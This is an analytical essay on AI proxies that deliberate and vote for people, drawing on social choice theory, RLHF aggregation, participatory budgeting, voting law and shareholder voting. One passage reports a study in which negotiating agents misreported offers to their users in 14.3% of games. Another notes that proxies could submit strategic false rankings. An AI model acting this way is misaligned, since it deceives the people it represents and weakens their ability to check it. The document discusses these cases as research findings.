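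The developers recorded only 12 exchanges in which users explained a correction to their proxy, about half of them after an email that pointed users to risky statements. Users mostly wanted to tone down absolute claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Some wanted to add a position that the proxy had left out, and one asked for simpler language.

The proxies' instructions may have caused some of these problems. The developers told proxies to take a clear position and not to hedge, to avoid bland summaries, but many people's real opinions are qualified. A better instruction would be to hedge as much as the principal did in the interview.

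Asking the proxy for a rewrite didn't always work. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The proxy accepted the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. In 3 of the 12 exchanges, users left without saving a new version.

A successful correction can also leave old mistakes in place, because it usually updates the proxy's memory and so its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already given in similar debates. The more debates a proxy has joined, the more work its principal has to do to correct those past opinions. Habermolt's developers propose dividing the memory into separate items and recording which opinions drew on each. If someone corrected her proxy's record of her view on nuclear power, for example, the platform could then find every debate where the proxy had used the old version.

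Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study watched and rated the discussion as it happened but could not correct their proxies. One suggested "more human involvement and not just in the very beginning". The proxies' authority was limited, however, because their instructions barred them from accepting or rejecting a proposal. They could only predict how their principals would respond. A natural next step would be to pause after the first draft and let the principals respond themselves.

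Evidence from negotiation suggests that such a pause would help but needs careful design. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which an agent either worked alone from written instructions or could consult its user, who was played by another model. Agents with an involved user won 13.7% more on average. A conversation at the start followed by passive replies gave about half of that gain, and a user who was passive throughout gave none. This suggests that an initial interview helps, and that consulting the principal during the discussion helps further.

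However, agents with a user present misled that user in 14.3% of games, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. This happened even with users who only sent neutral messages. The users were simulated and the games were mostly about money, so the rate could be quite different in a political discussion. Still, a person who checks on her proxy should see the actual messages and the current draft, because the proxy's account may be wrong.

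### Does anybody change their mind?

Many theorists value deliberation because it changes people's views as well as combining them. This effect, which they call preference transformation, is hard to achieve by proxy because the person who is supposed to learn from the discussion isn't there.

Anthis and colleagues give proxies a sensible rule for responding to good counterarguments. If the discussion disproves a principal's reason for holding a view, her proxy may argue for a different view, taking into account how readily she tends to change her mind. The proxy must present this as a prediction of what she would think, not claim that she has changed her mind. The principal could then confirm or reject the prediction, but the researchers did not test whether these predictions were right.

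The study measured whether participants' own views changed by having them divide the budget as they personally preferred before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when they had a proxy. Some of both figures is noise, because people who divide 100 points between four priorities rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The study had no control group that answered twice without any discussion in between, so the figures don't establish that being represented changes minds almost as much as taking part.

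The difference of 1.5 points is more informative, because the noise should affect both processes about equally. It suggests that taking part changes people's views slightly more than having a proxy does. Neither figure shows why people's views changed. They may have found an argument convincing or copied the group's budget after seeing it on the screen. A useful follow-up would include one group that sees only the final budget and another that sees nothing.

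On Habermolt, a user might change her view after reading the winning statement, but the platform records this in the same way as a correction of her agent's mistake. Its developers suggest asking users who edit an opinion to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". The first answer would reveal an error by the proxy. The second could be a sign of preference transformation, though it would still be hard to tell whether the debate or something else had changed the user's mind.

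People sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing with each other, and Low and Duys worry that they may gradually lose these skills if a proxy always argues for them. As a partial remedy, the proxy could send the person it represents the best argument it has encountered against her position and ask whether it changes her mind. Answering would take her a minute or two, and her answer would also test the proxy's prediction of how she would respond.

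## Combining many views into one decision

Even if every AI proxy voted exactly as the person it represents would after careful thought, these people would still disagree, and someone would have to choose an aggregation rule to turn their votes into one decision. The choice of rule can determine the result, and mathematicians have proved that no rule has all the properties most people would want.

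### A cycle with three voters

A town has one empty plot of land. Three residents' proxies correctly report how they rank the possible uses:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Housing | Clinic |
| Ben | Housing | Clinic | Park |
| Chloe | Clinic | Park | Housing |

Ana and Chloe prefer the park to housing, Ana and Ben prefer housing to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

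If the town votes on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the park and housing, the park wins and then loses to the clinic. If the first vote is between housing and the clinic, housing wins and then loses to the park. More accurate proxies wouldn't remove this cycle, because it comes from the residents' actual preferences.

### Arrow's theorem

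In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group. It sets four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
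- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of C. This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that one person's preference for A over B always becomes the group's, no matter what anyone else wants. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition, as the three residents found.

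Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual way out is to relax the fourth condition. Many reasonable rules do this, but they can disagree. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
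| 2 | C > B > A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest one, A's over B, and B wins.

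Three well-known rules therefore pick three different winners from the same ballots. Even if proxies filled in all 23 ballots without a mistake, the voters would still need to agree on a rule, preferably before they knew whom it would favour.

### Proxies and strategic voting

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a second theorem, about honest voting. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and allows at least three options to win. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, in some situations a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

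The 23 voters are in one of these situations under the Borda count. If two of the nine people who rank B > C > A pretend C is their last choice, C drops to 23 points and their favourite, B, wins with 24.

Some decisions can be made in a way that gives people no reason to exaggerate their views. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating something from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the result is the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by answering 0. The median would be 6 whether that person answered 3 or 0. The median works when people are choosing a number, such as a tax rate, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own answer. It doesn't help them choose between a park, housing and a clinic.

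AI proxies would probably make strategic voting more common. Most people don't know how others will vote and don't have time to work out which false ranking would help them. Conitzer and colleagues note that this ignorance may reduce manipulation, but compare relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security. A proxy could model the whole electorate and test thousands of false rankings. If many proxies did this, the ballots would no longer show what people wanted, and the people with the best proxies would gain most. An organiser who supplied all the proxies could make them report honestly, but couldn't stop people from lying to them.

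Proxies could also provide much more detailed votes. Few people would rank 100 projects or say how strongly they felt about each, but a proxy could do so in seconds. This detail is useful because Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, and rules that use the strength of preferences can avoid it. But those rules depend on Ana's 8 out of 10 meaning the same as Ben's, and they give people a reason to exaggerate. More detailed votes would give the group more rules to choose from, but some people would still lose under any of them.

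### How AI training combines people's preferences

AI developers also use an aggregation rule when they train a model on human feedback, often without describing it as one. This affects AI representatives because most of them run on models trained this way.

In the standard method, people called annotators see two answers to a question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that fits their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores of two answers, *y* and *z*, to the annotators' choices:

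P(an annotator prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a large gap predicts near-unanimity. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. But if annotators have different values, the scores merge those values into one ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this ranking matches the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats another answer picked at random.

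Suppose three annotators rank three answers A > B > C, and two rank them B > C > A:

| Answer | Borda points | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 70% |
| C | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 20% |

Under the Borda count, B wins by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five annotators prefer A to B. This is defensible because two annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Its critics think this leads it to favour bland ones, which is also a common complaint about statements written to maximise endorsement.

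The effect of C is harder to defend. All five annotators rank C just below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, but adding C makes B win. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the number of near-copies among the answers annotators compare can affect which views a model learns to favour. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

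Many developers also reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. In the example, this would make A win, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change whose preferences prevail.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to decide openly and deliberately who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the answers to each question, and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model predicts how different people would rate an answer, and a rule combines the predictions for a representative sample. On controversial questions, the rule could pick several answers and the AI could present them all. They expect this approach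 to produce fairer systems that have fewer blind spots and that more people would accept.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose three people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while two people value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority prefers A, but A's average value is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. Choosing A therefore gives people about half the average value that B would.

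Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this loss can get. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value it could have achieved to the average value it does achieve. In their model, people choose more consistently when they care more, so the pattern of choices contains some information about how strongly they feel. A number β describes how closely choices follow preferences, from almost random when β is low to reliably determined by even a slight preference when it is high.

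If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit, while the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad. Developers normally also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and the standard method's worst case can then grow exponentially with β. These results are for the worst combinations of preferences, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

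Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that does at least as well as any other mixture in comparisons across the population. If there is a cycle, its answer varies. For the town's empty plot, each option would have a one-third chance. This is fine for a chatbot, which can answer the same question differently on different days, but the town has to make a single choice, so it would have to decide by lottery whether to build the clinic.

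Asking people more questions could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under certain assumptions, reveal how different types of preference are distributed across the population. A developer could then choose, for example, to favour answers that leave nobody badly off. Proxies that can answer many questions might be useful here, if their answers were accurate.

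### A constitution for a chatbot

Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of comparisons. In constitutional AI, a model learns from a written list of principles, called a "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write one. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

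Participants used a version of Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies together each opinion group's estimated level of agreement.

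The software found two groups, and the lowest score that earned a place in the constitution was about 0.72. A statement therefore needed at least 72% agreement in each group, and about 85% in each if the two groups agreed equally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) correctly points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, though it required much more than a simple majority. The greater weakness is that a rule this strict leaves out whatever people seriously disagree about, so it doesn't settle any disputes.

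About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well in tests of maths and language, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

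The researchers still had a lot of influence. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as Anthropic's did, and acknowledged that there was no correct number. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. Nobody voted on what the model should do when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

### Several statements instead of one

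A group that can't agree on one statement might accept a short list that covers its main views. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a way to produce such a list from people's own words. Traditional voting theory assumes a fixed set of options, but an LLM can write new ones and predict what people would think of them. The method asks the LLM to do two things:

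- Predict how well a given statement would represent a given person. The paper calls this a discriminative query.
- Write a statement that a certain number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. This is a generative query.

To represent 100 people with five statements, the method first looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest of those 20 ratings. It assigns that statement to those 20 people, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining people until it has five statements.

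If the LLM performs both tasks perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation. Whenever 20 or more of the 100 people would all rate some possible statement at or above a given level, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at or above that level. A large group with similar views therefore can't be ignored completely, though most of its members could still be unhappy. Groups of fewer than 20 get no guarantee.

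Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy with GPT-4o. They surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population's gender balance and 2020 election votes, and generated five statements from their answers. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the overall ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 rated their statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o simply wrote five statements from all the answers at once, 78 gave their statement one of those ratings. The method was only slightly better than a plain prompt, at least on an issue where the main positions are familiar. Its larger advantage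 is that its intended guarantee is clear.

A legislature could use the five statements to understand what people think about abortion, but to decide what the law should be, it would still have to choose between positions that contradict each other.

### Can the losers check the result?

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) objects to letting an LLM combine people's views. They argue that democracy keeps the peace partly by giving losers a clear reason to accept defeat. People who lose a majority vote can see the count, and even under a complicated voting rule, an official can show them the formula that turned the votes into the result. When an LLM reads everyone's opinions and writes a conclusion, nobody can inspect the rule it applied, and a second run might produce a different conclusion. The losers also can't rule out that the model was biased or that somebody manipulated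 it with hidden instructions.

This objection is strong against asking an LLM for a verdict, but much weaker if the LLM only drafts options or fills in ballots and the votes are counted under a fixed, public rule. The organiser could publish the ballots without names so that anyone could repeat the count, and each person could check the ballot their proxy had cast. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the generated statements alongside statements written by other participants, and the organiser would reject the generated list if the votes showed that the list had ignored a large group with similar views.

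Publishing the rule for counting votes does not show why a proxy filled in its ballot as it did. If proxies make more mistakes about one side than the other, even a correct count will include those errors. Lazar and Manuali's objection therefore still applies to the ballots, unless enough people check their own or an outside body tests a sample.

### Dividing a budget fairly

Some decisions can have more than one winning side. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, and the money can pay for many projects. Cities usually fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out.

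Suppose ten voters have a budget of 10, and every project costs 2. Six voters want the same five sports projects, and the other four want the same five arts projects. Each sports project gets six votes and each arts project gets four, so the usual method spends the entire budget on sports.

The method of equal shares divides the budget among the voters first, so each controls 1. A project wins only if the people who voted for it can pay for it from their shares. The method considers the projects with the most votes first and splits the cost among their supporters:

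1. The six sports fans pay a third each for a sports project. After three projects they have spent everything.
2. The four arts fans pay a half each for an arts project. After two projects they have also spent everything.

| Method | Sports projects | Arts projects |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 2 |

The money rarely divides so evenly. With seven sports fans and three arts fans, the method would fund three sports projects and one arts project, and each group would have 1 left over. Cities therefore need an extra rule for unspent money. A common rule raises everyone's share slightly and repeats the calculation until it has used most of the real budget.

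The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted and that 17 of the 33 projects on the ballot won. Only seven would have won under the usual method. Under equal shares, the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, lost, and 12 cheaper ones won instead. 26% more citizens preferred the new voting methods after the vote than before it, and 44% more considered them fairer. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a rule that is harder to explain than counting votes, though far fewer people answered the survey after the vote than before it.

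The method also has drawbacks. The people who voted for the two rejected projects could reasonably complain that a cheaper, less popular idea won. Cities might also neglect large projects that can't be split into stages. And equal shares doesn't work for decisions that apply to everyone in the same way, such as whether to legalise abortion or go to war.

### When AI voted for people who stayed at home

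*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in EPJ Data Science in 2026) also used Aarau's data to test AI proxies. It used six LLMs to imitate more than 50,000 voters in simulations based on Aarau's budget and three US presidential elections. The models received information about each person, such as age, political interests and the kinds of project they favoured, and then voted. All six models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are old by now.

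The researchers compared AI and human ballots by how often they agreed about which of two options was better. Agreement averaged 84.5% for the US elections, where voters chose between two candidates. It fell to 28% for a practice vote in Aarau and to 6% for the real one, which had 33 projects. The AI proxies were close to useless there as representatives of individual citizens.

The collective results were much better. Under equal shares and a similar proportional method, the winners chosen by AI and human voters matched about 70% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Equal shares picks more winners, which makes a match easier, but its match rate was still 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

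The sports and arts example suggests why a proportional rule can limit the damage from errors. Suppose proxies mistakenly record two of the six sports fans as arts fans, so that arts fans appear to be the majority. Under the usual method, the result changes from five sports projects to five arts projects. Under equal shares, it changes from three sports and two arts projects to two sports and three arts, so the sports fans lose only one project.

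Majumdar and colleagues studied abstention by identifying Aarau voters who resembled typical non-voters because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed some of these people's ballots and replaced them with AI votes. Under equal shares, AI votes for people with little interest in politics brought the result up to 50% closer to the original than AI votes for randomly chosen people did. These AI votes mainly restored projects that had won originally but lost once the ballots were removed.

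This is weaker evidence for AI proxies than it may seem. Everyone in the Aarau data had voted, and real non-voters may want different things. Even without AI, equal shares gives very similar results when many voters are missing, because cheap projects need few supporters. With 80% of voters missing, it still funded 84% of the original winners, so it will also hide many mistakes by proxies. A simple predictive model did slightly better than the LLMs, so the LLMs' general knowledge gave them no advantage.

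Majumdar and colleagues hope that AI proxies could help people who want to take part but face some obstacle, until those people vote for themselves. They do not recommend replacing absent voters with AI. Some people abstain on purpose, perhaps as a protest, and a proxy that voted for them would misrepresent them however well it predicted their choices. A missing ballot looks the same in both cases, so a city would have to ask people before letting an AI vote for them.

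## Consenting to an AI proxy, limiting it and withdrawing it

Suppose a town lets residents hand their votes to AI proxies. Of its 1,000 voters, 600 accept and 400 continue to cast their own votes. A parking charge passes because most of the proxies favour it, and all 1,000 residents have to pay. The 400 who never agreed to be represented by a proxy are still bound by a rule that proxies helped to make.

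The 400 can't complain merely that their neighbours chose badly, since voters have always been free to copy a newspaper's recommendations or toss a coin. But the whole town is entitled to decide what counts as a vote, and letting software cast votes changes those rules. The town therefore needs both each user's consent to her own proxy and the community's consent to be bound by decisions that proxies help to make. Individual users can't supply the community's consent by signing up, because none of them can consent on a neighbour's behalf.

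### The case for giving everyone a proxy

Schneier (2023), in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, compares a ballot to a restaurant menu. A citizen may have detailed views on hundreds of issues, but she can only choose between a few candidates, so most of that information is lost. A device in her pocket with information about her views could vote in her name on issues large and small.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders developed the idea of AI proxies for voters in AI Frontiers. They point out that a popular ballot measure can fail because of one badly worded clause, and its supporters may then wait years to try again, whereas legislators can amend a bill and vote on it the next day. Proxies could give voters the same flexibility by choosing between many versions of a measure. In the most radical form of the idea, millions of proxies would debate and vote in one legislature, and call in their owners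 on the issues those owners cared about most. Schneier and Sanders also argue that proxies could make representation more equal. People who are in the minority in every district may never elect anyone, and poorer people vote less often, but a proxy could speak for each of them.

They consider a proxy that votes far more speculative than one that only gives advice. They write that proxy voting would fail if people had to worry about hackers or about a proxy biased towards the company that built it. Like Low and Duys, they worry about what people would lose if proxies did all the arguing.

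Lavi (2025) goes further in *One Person, One Bot*, proposing that the agents vote on every piece of legislation. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who brings expertise to a client's cause. A constitution that is hard to change would protect basic values from sudden swings in opinion.

Lavi's main doubt is that only people who already hold power could set up such a system, and they would be giving that power away. The reply, a version of Pascal's wager, is that if the present system is leading to disaster, even a small chance of something much better is worth pursuing. This is a reasonable argument for research but a weaker one for adoption, since anyone who ran a million agents badly or dishonestly could leave people worse off than they are now.

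### Can voters authorise the system itself?

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that learns what the whole population wants and designs better policies than politicians do. Politicians start to copy its proposals. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy decisions.

Slater assumes that Landru's laws are good and match what people would want if they were fully informed, but thinks something is still missing. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can reasonably object, even if she would have ordered the same furniture, because it matters to her that she makes the decision.

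Slater explains this by the value of autonomy, drawing on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of it. To be autonomous, people must decide for themselves what is valuable and be responsible for the shape their lives take. Their lives must result recognisably from their own choices, and they must be liable for the consequences. Slater applies the same idea to whole societies, arguing that a society that merely receives good laws from Landru has not made them its own.

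Landru's citizens authorised it in the referendum, but a society is autonomous over a period of time, so the public needs a regular say. Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep the system, and accepts that such votes would be enough if they were more frequent. The public must also know something about the policies and the reasons for them. Not everyone has to understand Landru's reasoning, as long as some people do and can explain it to the rest. Slater would prefer the AI to propose laws and the public to vote on them.

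The reply is stronger than the fifty-year example suggests. If citizens voted on Landru every four years and could read its reasons for each law, they would authorise it about as much as they now authorise a parliament, most of whose laws they have never read. Unless voting is a duty that people must perform themselves, the main remaining problem is whether they could still say no to Landru. After thirty years, there might be no experienced politicians left to take over. People would also have to cast at least the votes on whether to keep AI proxies themselves, because otherwise the system would be renewing its own mandate.

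Personal proxies do better than Landru on Slater's test, because each citizen can step in on any issue. But if a citizen never steps in and doesn't know what her proxy votes for, it is hard to call the resulting laws her choice.

### What an individual's consent requires

A person's consent to an AI proxy must be informed and have a definite scope. She must also be able to correct the proxy or withdraw her consent easily, and must not suffer for refusing. These conditions are harder to meet than they seem, because people tend to stay with the default.

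Event Horizon, a project that ran voting agents for a blockchain organisation in 2025, told users in its post *The mission* that they could set up an agent by answering a few questions in under two minutes. The agent then voted until its owner told it otherwise. Nobody can consider in two minutes all the proposals that might come up over several years. A better agreement would define the proxy's scope by listing the topics, setting an end date, and specifying whether the proxy may argue as well as vote and whether it acts as a delegate or a trustee. In a related dispute about scope, an actor has sued over the use of her likeness for Diella.

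The most useful information about a proxy is how often it mispredicts its owner's answers. Event Horizon asked whether people would rather have 10 humans voting or 10,000 agents that were 90% accurate, but the 90% was hypothetical. Schneier and Sanders suggest a better approach, in which the proxy guesses its owner's answers to real or invented questions and then checks with her. If it gets 17 out of 20 right, she knows that it is probably useful but makes mistakes. With so small a sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

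Defaults matter most for withdrawal. According to *Event Horizon Updates*, Event Horizon planned to follow up with users after votes, but also assumed that people who kept using their agents were satisfied. Those users may have forgotten about their agents. On Habermolt, few users ever revised what their proxies wrote. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. If Vanguard had enrolled everyone and let them opt out, most would probably have stayed in. Neither participation rate would show how many people wanted the service.

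A proxy should therefore start only when someone asks for it, and should abstain if that person hasn't confirmed it for, say, a year. The drawback is that the people most likely to miss a reminder to confirm are the busy people proxies are supposed to help.

Refusing a proxy may become difficult even if the government promises not to fine anyone for it. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items. If a ballot has 300 items and each takes ten minutes to understand, a person without a proxy needs 50 hours to vote on all of them. She can spend that time, skip items and lose influence, or accept a proxy despite her objection. To keep refusal realistic, the state would have to limit ballots to what an unaided person can manage, and so lose much of the benefit of proxies.

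### People who never opted in

Slater's Landru learns about the public from surveys or by monitoring social media, so it would use data from people who had never agreed to take part. Ordinary proxies could do this on a smaller scale. A proxy that reads its owner's email also reads what her friends wrote to her about politics. Even a person who gives no data is still fairly predictable from the answers of people like her.

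No opt-out can completely prevent such guesses, but the law can control what officials do with them. A simulated opinion could count as evidence, much like an opinion poll, if officials label it clearly and check it against real people. It should never count as a ballot, because a vote cast in the name of someone who has not authorised a proxy is a forgery, even if she would have voted the same way.

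### Where the law requires a human voter

Countries differ on whether anyone may cast another person's vote. Germany's Federal Electoral Act requires citizens to vote personally and bars representatives. Germans can vote by post, because "personally" refers to who makes the choice, not where. Voters who cannot read or have a disability may have a helper, but the helper can only carry out a choice the voter has made and stated. By that standard, an AI system might help a voter fill in a form but couldn't work out her choice for her.

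The United Kingdom lets voters appoint a human proxy. The proxy must be eligible to vote and can act for at most four people, of whom no more than two may be ordinary voters living in the country. The limit stops anyone from collecting a large block of votes. A company whose model voted for a million people would defeat the limit's purpose, even if each person had a separate agent.

In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, Frazier describes a hypothetical case in which a state builds a clone of each voter from tax returns, social media profiles and streaming accounts, and lets the clones fill in ballots. The clones cast about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate for Congress sues. Frazier notes that the United States has not adopted proxy voting, but the state argues that it was fairly common in colonial America, that no federal law bans AI agents, and that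 the state has the power to decide how elections are run. The candidate replies that the country's founders would never have tolerated a vote cast without the voter's active involvement. The developers say the clone and the voter are the same, so using the clone is like googling how to vote.

The developers' argument is the weakest, because even the best digital twins often answer differently from the people they copy, and someone who googles how to vote still makes the choice herself. Frazier believes the Constitution prohibits counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast, although no court has ruled on this hypothetical. An agent that only recommends a vote and leaves its owner to cast it avoids the problem in all three countries.

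### The secret ballot

A secret ballot protects people from bribery and threats because a voter can't prove how she voted, even if she wants to. An AI proxy undermines this protection because its owner needs a record of its votes to check it, and an employer or a violent partner could force her to show them that record. The proxy also stores her reasons and doubts, which reveal much more than a ballot does. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, and a company that relies on consent to use them must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

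Lavi replies that armies and banks keep their most sensitive work on computers and mostly manage to protect it. Lavi adds that people seem to care less about political privacy than they used to, since many post their views online, and that they would have less reason to hide them if power were spread among all citizens.

The comparison with banks is misleading because banks detect fraud by keeping records of who did what, and a secret ballot exists to prevent such records. Posting some opinions online is also different from having to reveal all of them. Spreading power among citizens would not protect a woman from her husband or a worker from his boss.

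Event Horizon shows how quickly efforts to prevent cheating can reduce users' privacy. After someone used multiple identities to gain extra votes, the project announced that it would track users' internet addresses, block services that hide them, and freeze suspicious agents. It could also read every conversation between a user and her agent. It justified this by calling access to its voting pool "a free privilege and not a right". A state can't call voting a privilege, but it would still have to make sure that each person had only one proxy.

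In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that learn from users' past actions and vote for them. BeTrueCore responded in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* that people should vote for themselves under cryptographic protection. This would keep their votes secret but would not solve their lack of time. As a compromise, a proxy could run on its owner's phone and recommend how to vote, and she would then cast her own vote in secret. Since she could ignore the recommendation, a record of it would not prove how she voted, though it would still reveal a lot about her opinions.

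### Shareholders already delegate

People who own shares through a fund usually delegate the voting to its manager, who may delegate it to somebody else. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, gives a senior US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) official's account of how this went wrong. In 1988 the Department of Labor declared that voting was part of a pension manager's duty to clients. Managers gradually adopted a policy of voting on everything, and bought advice from a handful of firms to keep up. Those firms gained great influence over companies without owning any shares in them.

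Daly was arguing for a change in policy, and the firms would no doubt describe their role differently, but the mechanism is relevant to AI. If every citizen's proxy had to vote on every bill, millions of people would need a cheap source of political judgment, and a few AI companies would probably supply it.

The SEC has since said that advisers don't have to vote all their clients' shares. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that firms running index funds may abstain or stop voting. The guidance also allows mirror voting, in which a fund copies the split among other shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors direct its votes.

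*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes AI proxies as a way to make pass-through voting less work. An investor would answer questions about her views, and a model would estimate the probability that she supports each proposal. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by money:

support = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund and pᵢ is the probability that she is in favour. If three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, support is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.61, or 61%. The fund could cast 61% of its votes in favour, or all of them. Each investor would get a notification with the proxy's vote and its reasons, and could correct the vote.

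A vote at Goldman Sachs shows how much the default could matter. In 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and the holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Opponents therefore held about 25% of all shares and supporters about 50%. If all the absent shareholders' votes had been cast automatically, opposition would have fallen from a third to a quarter if those votes followed the board, and the result would have been roughly a tie if they went against it.

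Funds would be a good place to study these effects, because their investors have hundreds of proposals to vote on each year. A fund could randomly assign investors either proxies that expire annually or proxies that run until cancelled. It could then ask a sample from each group to vote directly, and see which group's proxies had drifted further from their owners' views. The proposal also leaves open whether explanations make investors more engaged or just more willing to leave everything to the proxy.

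### AI voters in blockchain organisations

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members hold digital tokens that give them votes, and software can carry out the results automatically. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) note in *DAO-AI* that turnout often falls well below 10%. They tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and found that it largely agreed with the human results. This is weak evidence for AI proxies, because the system's inputs included how the voting was going, and its task was to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long term, not to represent any individual.

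Other DAOs have let agents cast real votes. On the UOMI Network, agents vote on behalf of token holders under rules fixed in advance, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026). The best-documented case is Event Horizon's work for Arbitrum, a blockchain network.

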